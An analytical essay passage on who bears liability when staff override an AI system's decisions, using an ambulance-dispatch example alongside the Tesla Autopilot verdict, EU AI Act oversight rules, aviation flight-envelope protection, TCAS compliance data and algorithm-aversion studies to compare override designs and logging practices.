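Contracts can protect developers from negligence claims. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* describes *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, a case about software for preventing heart disease. The licence gave the clinic final responsibility for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so the court held that the developer owed no duty of care on those matters. An ambulance service that insists on making the final decisions under a similar licence may also take on most of the liability.

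American lawyers still dispute whether AI software is a product or a service. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Under the directive, a manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes the victim because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If the override feature was defective, the developer could not reduce the family's compensation because of the dispatcher's mistake, though it might later seek a contribution from the service.

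The directive makes courts presume a causal link when an AI is too complex for the victim to explain, but only if the victim shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. Htin's description omits that condition. The rule would probably matter little here, because the family can see what the override did without knowing how the AI works.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury has divided fault between a driver who overrode a driving system and the company that built it. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at more than 60 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise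 control, as Tesla (2025) pointed out in its motion against the verdict.

According to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the car had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and one of the pedestrians, but it did not warn McGee or brake. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, made sure drivers paid attention, and made the car respond to the obstacles. They also said Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. McGee had settled with them separately.

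In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that in most fatal Autopilot crashes the person killed was the driver. If a jury divided responsibility the same way in such a case, the driver's family would recover nothing in most states, because the driver was mostly at fault.

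Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla was still urging the court to set the verdict aside on 9 November 2026 (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026), so the 33% allocation may be overturned.

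The case differs from the ambulance example, mainly because nobody established that McGee had overridden a correct decision. Tesla says no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash at that speed. The plaintiffs said the system failed to respond and that Tesla should have designed it to do so. On either account, Autopilot was not about to stop the car safely when McGee interfered. The dispatcher, by contrast, replaced a rating that would have sent the ambulance in time.

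McGee also made no judgement about the machine because he was looking for his phone, whereas the dispatcher saw the AI's rating and decided against it. McGee was Tesla's customer, so Tesla did not have to pay his 67% share of the damages as an employer would have.

On appeal, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies contend that ordinary buyers in 2019 would not have expected a car to take control back from a driver who was steering and accelerating. They add that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane could stop for hazards that do not exist and be hit from behind. An operations chief could defend an open override similarly, by saying that a system that blocks overrides will sometimes block correct ones. His defence is weaker in one respect, because he employed the dispatchers and could train them and watch how they used the override, whereas Tesla had to rely largely on warnings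 and the car's own monitoring.

The jury's 33% covers several alleged defects and the warnings together, so we cannot tell how much fault lay in letting the driver override the car. The verdict still shows that jurors can put part of the fault on a system's designer even when its user behaved recklessly.

### Laws that require a human

The chief cannot always avoid these problems by making the AI's ratings binding. Under the EU's AI Act, systems that classify emergency calls or prioritise ambulance dispatch are high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, an overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

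This doesn't require every dispatcher to be able to lower every rating alone. The Act leaves room for an organisation to choose its overseers, so a service could plausibly give the power to a shift supervisor, provided the supervisor can use it in time. A rating that nobody on duty could lower would be much harder to reconcile with Article 14.

Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A chief who gave dispatchers the power to override but never taught them where the AI tends to fail would have trouble showing that he had met this requirement. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. It does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, but it does require that they understand the system's capacities and limits, which gives a service reason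 to teach them about both tendencies.

An amending law postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws. Until then, a family could not sue over a breach of Article 26, and even afterwards the Act itself would not give them damages. The EU withdrew a planned directive on AI liability, so national courts will decide whether a breach of the Act is evidence of negligence.

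The General Data Protection Regulation may also rule out a fully binding rating. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover explicit consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises with safeguards. The priority of an ambulance surely has a significant effect, and a caller with chest pain can't give considered consent, so a service would probably need a specific law authorising binding ratings. Article 22 may apply even if the service treats the rating as advice. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

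American states have reserved narrower sets of decisions for people. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or modify care for an insured patient on grounds of medical necessity. A 2025 Illinois law forbids AI from making therapeutic decisions in psychotherapy without a licensed professional's review. Htin also mentions a California proposal, SB 833, that would require human approval before AI acts in critical infrastructure.

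The California insurance law treats the two kinds of error differently by letting software approve care but requiring a person to take responsibility for refusing it. An ambulance service that copied this rule would let the AI rate a call urgent by itself but have a dispatcher confirm every low rating. The rule would not have stopped the dispatcher in the example, because she downgraded a call that the AI had rated urgent.

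### Penalties for using a required power

An employer in the EU may have to give someone the power to override an AI and then pay when that person uses it wrongly. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers, whom people blame for whichever choice turns out badly.

The law can consistently require that staff have the power to override an AI and penalise them for using it carelessly. But if courts treated disagreeing with a more accurate AI as careless in itself, staff would avoid overriding it. In practice, patients would then lose most of the protection that Article 14 is meant to give them.

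Whether this happens depends largely on how judges use the AI's record. If they accept Froomkin and colleagues' prediction in its simplest form, a dispatcher who wrongly overrides the AI has almost lost her case once the family's lawyer quotes the 95%. If they follow Berz, she can defend herself by explaining what she heard and why it mattered. Berz's approach fits existing negligence law better, because a choice must be unreasonable, not merely wrong, to be negligent.

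Liability also depends on how much time the employer gives staff to think. Froomkin and colleagues expect hospitals to save money by having fewer doctors review more of the AI's diagnoses. Each review would become more cursory, while the doctor's liability for a mistake stayed the same. A dispatcher with four callers waiting may likewise have no time to ask the question that a court later says she should have asked. A judge who takes her workload into account can still award the family damages by finding the service negligent for running the room that way.

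## How the design of an override changes who answers for it

The chief decides how staff can override the AI long before the dispatcher takes the call. If he gives her a button that lowers a rating at once, she alone decides what happens to the patient, but if a colleague has to agree, two people decide. Blame requires control and knowledge, so a change to the software can move blame from one person to another even when the dispatcher hears the same call and wants to do the same thing.

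The table shows her downgrade under seven designs, starting with the least restrictive. In each, the AI has correctly rated the call urgent.

| Design | What happens to her downgrade | Who had the control and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | It takes effect at once | The dispatcher, if the chief told her how accurate the AI is |
| Stated reason and log | It takes effect, with her reason on record | The dispatcher, and the chief once the log shows a pattern |
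| Delay or warning | It takes effect if she persists | The dispatcher, if the warning contained something useful |
| Second person confirms | It fails if the colleague disagrees | Both, if the colleague had time to listen |
| Only towards caution | The software refuses it | The chief, for patients who wait because of needless dispatches |
| Only at low AI confidence | The software refuses it if the AI was confident | The chief and developer for the threshold; the dispatcher for calls below it |
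| No override, with appeal | The rating stands while the supervisor decides | The supervisor, if he can hear the call; the chief for how fast appeals work |

### Overrides that one person can make

With a free override, the dispatcher can correct every AI mistake she notices, but nothing stops her from making her own. She has complete control over the decision, but what she knows when she makes it depends largely on the chief, who decides whether she learns the AI's track record and sees which of the caller's words it picked up.

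Requiring a reason leaves her in control of the rating, which drops once she types "patient chatting in background". The requirement may stop a downgrade made out of irritation, but it won't stop an honest misjudgement. It mainly changes what other people know. Suppose 30 entries in three months mention chatting patients, and ambulance crews found many of those patients seriously ill. The chief can now see a dangerous habit, and he is to blame if he does nothing about it.

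Managers can spoil such a log by treating overrides as a sign of skill. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model of workers who care about looking competent. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, each override would prove that the worker was skilled, so less skilled workers have a reason to override too, even when the algorithm's evidence is better than theirs. The paper adds that someone who never overrides may struggle to justify keeping their job. A dispatcher who fears that the AI will replace her therefore already has a reason to override it.

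A delay or warning catches slips, such as changing the wrong call, and gives the dispatcher a moment to ask the caller another question. It doesn't stop a downgrade she firmly believes in. An "Are you sure?" prompt gives her no information, and after a few weeks she will click through it without reading. A note that most downgrades of chest-pain calls last year were wrong is far more useful, and a dispatcher who has read it can't claim she didn't know. But if the chief puts a warning on every change, he mostly creates evidence against his staff without helping them decide.

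### Confirmation by a second person

In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, half of them urgent, a dispatcher who always followed her own judgement would wrongly lower 95 urgent ratings and rightly lower 20. Suppose a colleague who is also right 80% of the time judges each of those calls independently and must agree before the rating is lowered. This check would block 76 of the wrong downgrades, but also 4 of the right ones.

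But the colleague may agree because he is busy and trusts her. If he approves half of the requests without listening, 57 wrong downgrades go through, three times as many. Even an attentive colleague will share some of her errors. She may also take less care because she expects him to catch her mistakes.

If the colleague had time to listen to the call and didn't, he shares the blame. If he was handling eight calls of his own, he had no real control over the decision he signed, and the chief should answer for requiring a check that the colleague had no time to do. The chief can make rubber-stamping harder by having the reviewer choose a priority before seeing the dispatcher's, as a radiologist can examine a scan before seeing the AI's result. The chief can also mix in recorded calls with downgrades known to be wrong and count how many of those downgrades the reviewers reject.

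Pilots have no time for a second opinion on a TCAS advisory, because they should start responding within five seconds. An ambulance control room usually has time when an employee wants to downgrade a call, because the urgent rating can stand until a colleague decides. The wait matters mainly when ambulances are scarce. The check should apply only to downgrades, because a minute's wait could kill a patient whose call the AI has rated too low. A service that leaves one person on duty at night, as Skyguide did, needs someone on call to confirm downgrades.

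### Limits on direction and confidence

If dispatchers can only raise ratings, this patient gets the ambulance. On the earlier figures, this rule led to less than half as much harm overall as never overriding. But it prevents a dispatcher from lowering a rating even when a crew has radioed in that the patient is walking home. The higher rating is clearly the cautious option only while there are enough ambulances. Suppose the last one goes to that man and another caller dies waiting. The dispatcher knew the man was well but could not lower his rating. The chief chose to run that risk, and whether he is to blame depends on whether he had good evidence that the rule saved more patients than it harmed.

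The chief could instead allow overrides only when the AI reports low confidence. Suppose the AI is right on 950 of the 1,000 calls, and 40 of its 50 errors are among 100 calls it marks as uncertain. If dispatchers decide those 100 calls and are still right on 80%, the service's errors fall from 50 to 30. The experiment with radiologists by Agarwal and colleagues gives this design some support, because the AI's predictions did harm when the AI was uncertain. But calls that are hard for the AI are probably hard for people too. If dispatchers are right on only 55 of the 100, the service makes 55 errors, five more than the AI would make alone.

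There also remain ten confident errors that dispatchers are not allowed to correct. An AI that has mixed up two callers may be very confident about the wrong one. If a patient dies because of such an error, the dispatcher knew about it but had no power to correct it. If the AI was right but uncertain and she wrongly lowered the rating, she has a better excuse than usual, because the service had marked the case as one for her own judgement.

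### No override, with an appeal

Under the strictest design, the dispatcher can only ask the supervisor to change a rating. She can be blamed for saying nothing when she notices that the AI has mixed up two callers, but not for the rating itself. The supervisor controls the rating but knows about the call only second-hand unless he listens to it. If he grants every appeal without listening, staff can in effect override the AI whenever they like, with one extra step. If he is too busy to answer, patients have no protection from the AI's mistakes. The danger is greatest when the AI has rated a call too low, so the software should send an ambulance while he considers an appeal to raise a rating.

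### How restrictions affect the sense of responsibility

*Don't blame me*, by Faas, Uth and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 274 participants monitored a simulated delivery drone on ten short flights. On each flight the drone got into trouble, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject all the available ones. The screen listed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. The right action was always available until the tenth flight, when every action led to a crash.

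Participants then rated how responsible they were for the crash. Those left with one action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no detectable difference among the other groups. The one-action group also decided more accurately and faster, but cutting the choice from six actions to two brought no detectable improvement. Participants rejected all the available actions in fewer than 2% of decisions.

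Judgements of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between the groups. Judgements of the AI's responsibility did differ between the one-action and six-action groups in the results, although the abstract reports no difference.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening people's sense of responsibility, as long as they leave a meaningful choice. They warn against pseudo-choices, which leave a person nominally in charge but unable to prevent harm. However, the only restriction that improved accuracy left no real choice, which is a problem for a chief who hopes to restrict staff and keep them engaged.

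They also suggest that it would be unreasonable to hold an overseer responsible if the AI left a choice between one suitable and one unsuitable action. That goes too far, because the dispatcher choosing between "urgent" and "not urgent" is in that position, and she can be to blame for the wrong choice if she had good reason to know which was right.

The experiment measured how responsible people felt, which is different from how much blame they deserved. No participant could have prevented the last crash, yet those with several useless options felt more responsible for it than those with one. A dispatcher with a confirmation button and no time to use it may likewise blame herself for a death that her chief's design made hard to prevent. The participants were probably not experts, nobody was in danger, and the questionnaire did not cover the organisation that had deployed the drone.

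### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about how far computers should restrict pilots. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers process the pilot's inputs before the wing and tail surfaces move. Engineers can therefore program flight-envelope protection, which keeps speed, bank, pitch and the load on the airframe within limits. According to Aviation Today (1999), an Airbus does not let the pilot exceed 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 G). In a Boeing 777, warnings sound and the controls become heavier near the limit, but the pilot can still exceed it. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* quotes Boeing's principle that the pilot is the final authority.

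Ron Rogers, an Airbus pilot who worked on aircraft development for a pilots' association, wanted a button that would allow an extra half G with each press, up to 3.5 G. He argued that a pilot heading for a mountain should be free to strain the aircraft, because its structure "is more severely compromised by terrain impact". Pilots who agreed with him cited a China Airlines 747 that fell about six miles over the Pacific in 1985. The aircraft exceeded 5 G during the dive and lost parts of its tail, but the crew landed it safely.

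John Lauber of Airbus replied that Airbus's system would have given up altitude to maintain speed, so the aircraft would never have fallen out of control. An extra half G could also push an aircraft into a stall, and he said there were no data on which to base training for such a button. His point about training also applies to the ambulance service, where a chief who adds an emergency override for very rare cases has to teach dispatchers to use it with almost no examples.

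Accident figures don't settle whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Airbus (2023) reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of aircraft with flight-envelope protection. But its examples of such aircraft include Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, and recent aircraft are better than old ones in many other ways.

The two designs divide responsibility differently. If an Airbus hits a ridge that a 3 G pull would have cleared, the pilot could not have pulled the extra half G, so the people who set and approved the limit have to answer for it. If a Boeing pilot damages the aircraft by pulling 4 G for no good reason, the warnings and the heavy controls show that he knew what he was doing. Aviation Today presents the pilot's ultimate responsibility as a reason for letting him override the limits. By the same reasoning, a pilot can't be responsible for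 failing to do what the computers prevented.

Hard limits can also disappear. Airbus says that some or all of its protections may become unavailable after certain combinations of failures, so the pilot gets more freedom when the aircraft is in worse condition. Dispatchers who are never allowed to override the AI would face something similar when it breaks down and they have to rate every call themselves.

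A limit on G depends on the strength of the airframe, which engineers can test in advance, whereas the AI's rating may be wrong about this patient. A closer equivalent would be a limit on how far the dispatcher can downgrade a call. The dispatcher could lower an urgent call by one level, for example, but never send it to a nurse line.

### When the autopilot follows the advisory

Pilots often respond poorly to the collision-avoidance system TCAS, even though the rules have ranked its advisories above a controller's orders since 2003. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace.

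| Method | Followed correctly after 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: has the aircraft reached the required vertical speed? | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Lenient: allows for a five-second reaction and normal acceleration | 55.0% | 53.7% |

The strict method is unfair at eight seconds because a pilot who reacts on time may not yet have reached the required speed. Under the lenient method, another 31.4% were moving the right way at eight seconds, but too slowly or too late. Pilots did worst with instructions to climb or descend, following them correctly in at most 33% of cases under either method.

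Most of these failures were probably not overrides like the one in the ambulance example. A weak response suggests hesitation or poor technique more than disagreement, though Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. The share of crews who went the wrong way is also uncertain. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a reminder from the controllers' and pilots' federations, cites 34% from the study's first edition. The lenient method, which came later, found around 5% for climb and descend instructions. An ambulance service's total will also vary greatly depending on what it counts as an override.

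Airbus has developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* reports that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of cases, based on more than 130,000 flights, though they could return to the manual procedure at any time. When Airbus published the article, before May 2022, only slightly more than 30% of its A320-family and A330 aircraft had the function active.

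The 91% is the manufacturer's own figure and measures acceptance, not accidents prevented. SESAR JU, a European air traffic research partnership, modelled automatic responses within four seconds and found that they made flying safer at every compliance rate it assumed. But Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* that automatic execution greatly reduced compliance with a crossing climb, in which an aircraft climbs through the other one's altitude, even though it increased full compliance overall. The chief should therefore check how a new design performs on unusual calls as well as on average.

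With this function, the autopilot flies the advisory unless the pilot takes over. When pilots fly by hand, one who is slow to follow an advisory can look the same on radar as one who defies it. Investigators can more easily see that a pilot chose to go against the advisory if he had to take over from the autopilot to do it. The same is true of a dispatcher who has to override AI ratings that take effect by default.

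### Letting staff adjust the AI slightly

Staff may also accept an AI more readily if they can change its decisions a little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked 288 people to predict how high-school students had ranked on a maths test, using nine facts about each student. A statistical model used the same facts, and participants knew it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model's forecasts over their own when they could not change them, compared with 76% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles.

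The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second study, with 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't change, 71% chose one they could adjust by 10 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by only 2. In a third study, participants made ten forecasts, learned how they had done, and chose a method for ten more. The average errors in the second round were as follows.

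| Method | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Model, with adjustments of up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, with unlimited adjustments | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 |

Combining the first study's choices with these errors gives a rough estimate of how much adjustment helps, though people chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. If 32% accept a fixed model and the rest rely on themselves, the average error is about 22.5 percentiles. If 76% accept an adjustable model, it is about 19.5. If an employer can make everyone use the fixed model, it is 18.2. Allowing adjustment is therefore worth the added error when staff could otherwise ignore the AI, but the argument for it is much weaker when the AI's ratings take effect by default. Even then, resentment is a concern, because participants forced to use the model unchanged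 were less satisfied with the process, and just 12% later chose to use only the model, compared with 30% of those who had been able to adjust it.

The result applies only partly to the dispatcher. Moving a forecast by two percentiles does little harm, but lowering a call's priority by one step may mean a much longer wait. The participants also had no information that the model lacked. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments may improve accuracy when people do have such information, as a dispatcher does when she hears that the AI has mixed up two callers.

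The chief could give dispatchers control over some lower-risk decisions, such as the order of calls with the same priority. He could also consult them about how readily the AI should rate calls as urgent. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that control over a model's settings can make users more satisfied and reduce later adjustments, and that people are often good at avoiding the worst settings even if they don't find the best ones.

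### What the chief should write down beforehand

Whatever design he chooses, the chief should record its terms before anyone is hurt. He should first settle whether the AI's rating is advice, a default or binding. Otherwise, after a mistake, he can choose whichever answer blames the dispatcher, whether she wrongly overrode the rating or wrongly left it alone. He should list the grounds for an override, with examples, and say which changes need a second person. If he also records why he chose the design, which errors he expected it to allow and what evidence would make him change it, an inquiry can judge him by what he knew at the time.

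Training records need more detail than names and dates. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of a study of pilots, reports that training covered unusual advisories such as crossing climbs only around 30% of the time. Among pilots involved in cases where crews had not followed TCAS, about 5% reported no training on it in the previous five years. A dispatcher's record should show which kinds of call she practised, whether she saw the AI be wrong as well as right, and how well she did.

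The chief also needs a schedule for reviewing past overrides. IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, a guide to checking crews' responses from recorded flight data, offers a model. Michalski and Drozdowski want airlines to do such monitoring, give crews feedback and correct problems. The record of each review should include what the chief changed as a result. If the records show that he read about the same mistake four times and did nothing, he can't blame the fifth on one careless dispatcher.

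### What the log must contain

A log that records only the AI's rating, the dispatcher's change to it and the patient's death makes her look as bad as possible. A fair inquiry needs enough information to reconstruct the situation that she and everyone else involved faced.

| What to log | What it helps an inquiry to establish |
|---|---|
| The AI's rating, confidence and software version | Which decision she rejected |
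| The screen as she saw it, with any warnings | What she knew about the AI |
| The call recording and the transcript the AI used | Whether she had private information |
| Her change and her reason, with times | What she relied on before anyone knew the outcome |
| Who reviewed the change, what they heard and for how long | Whether the second opinion was genuine |
| Calls waiting, ambulances free and staff on duty | How much time she had, and who else needed help |
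| What the crew found, including on calls she left alone | How often overrides and acceptances turn out right |

The log should also include changes the software refused and appeals the supervisor turned down. Otherwise, a strict design will look safer than it is, because nobody will see the correct overrides it prevented.

Dispatchers are more likely to invent reasons for an override if they expect managers to search the log for mistakes. The chief can reduce this by using routine reviews for training, not discipline. The software should save each reason when it is entered and block later edits. Someone other than the chief should control the log, because it is evidence about the chief's decisions as well as the dispatchers'.
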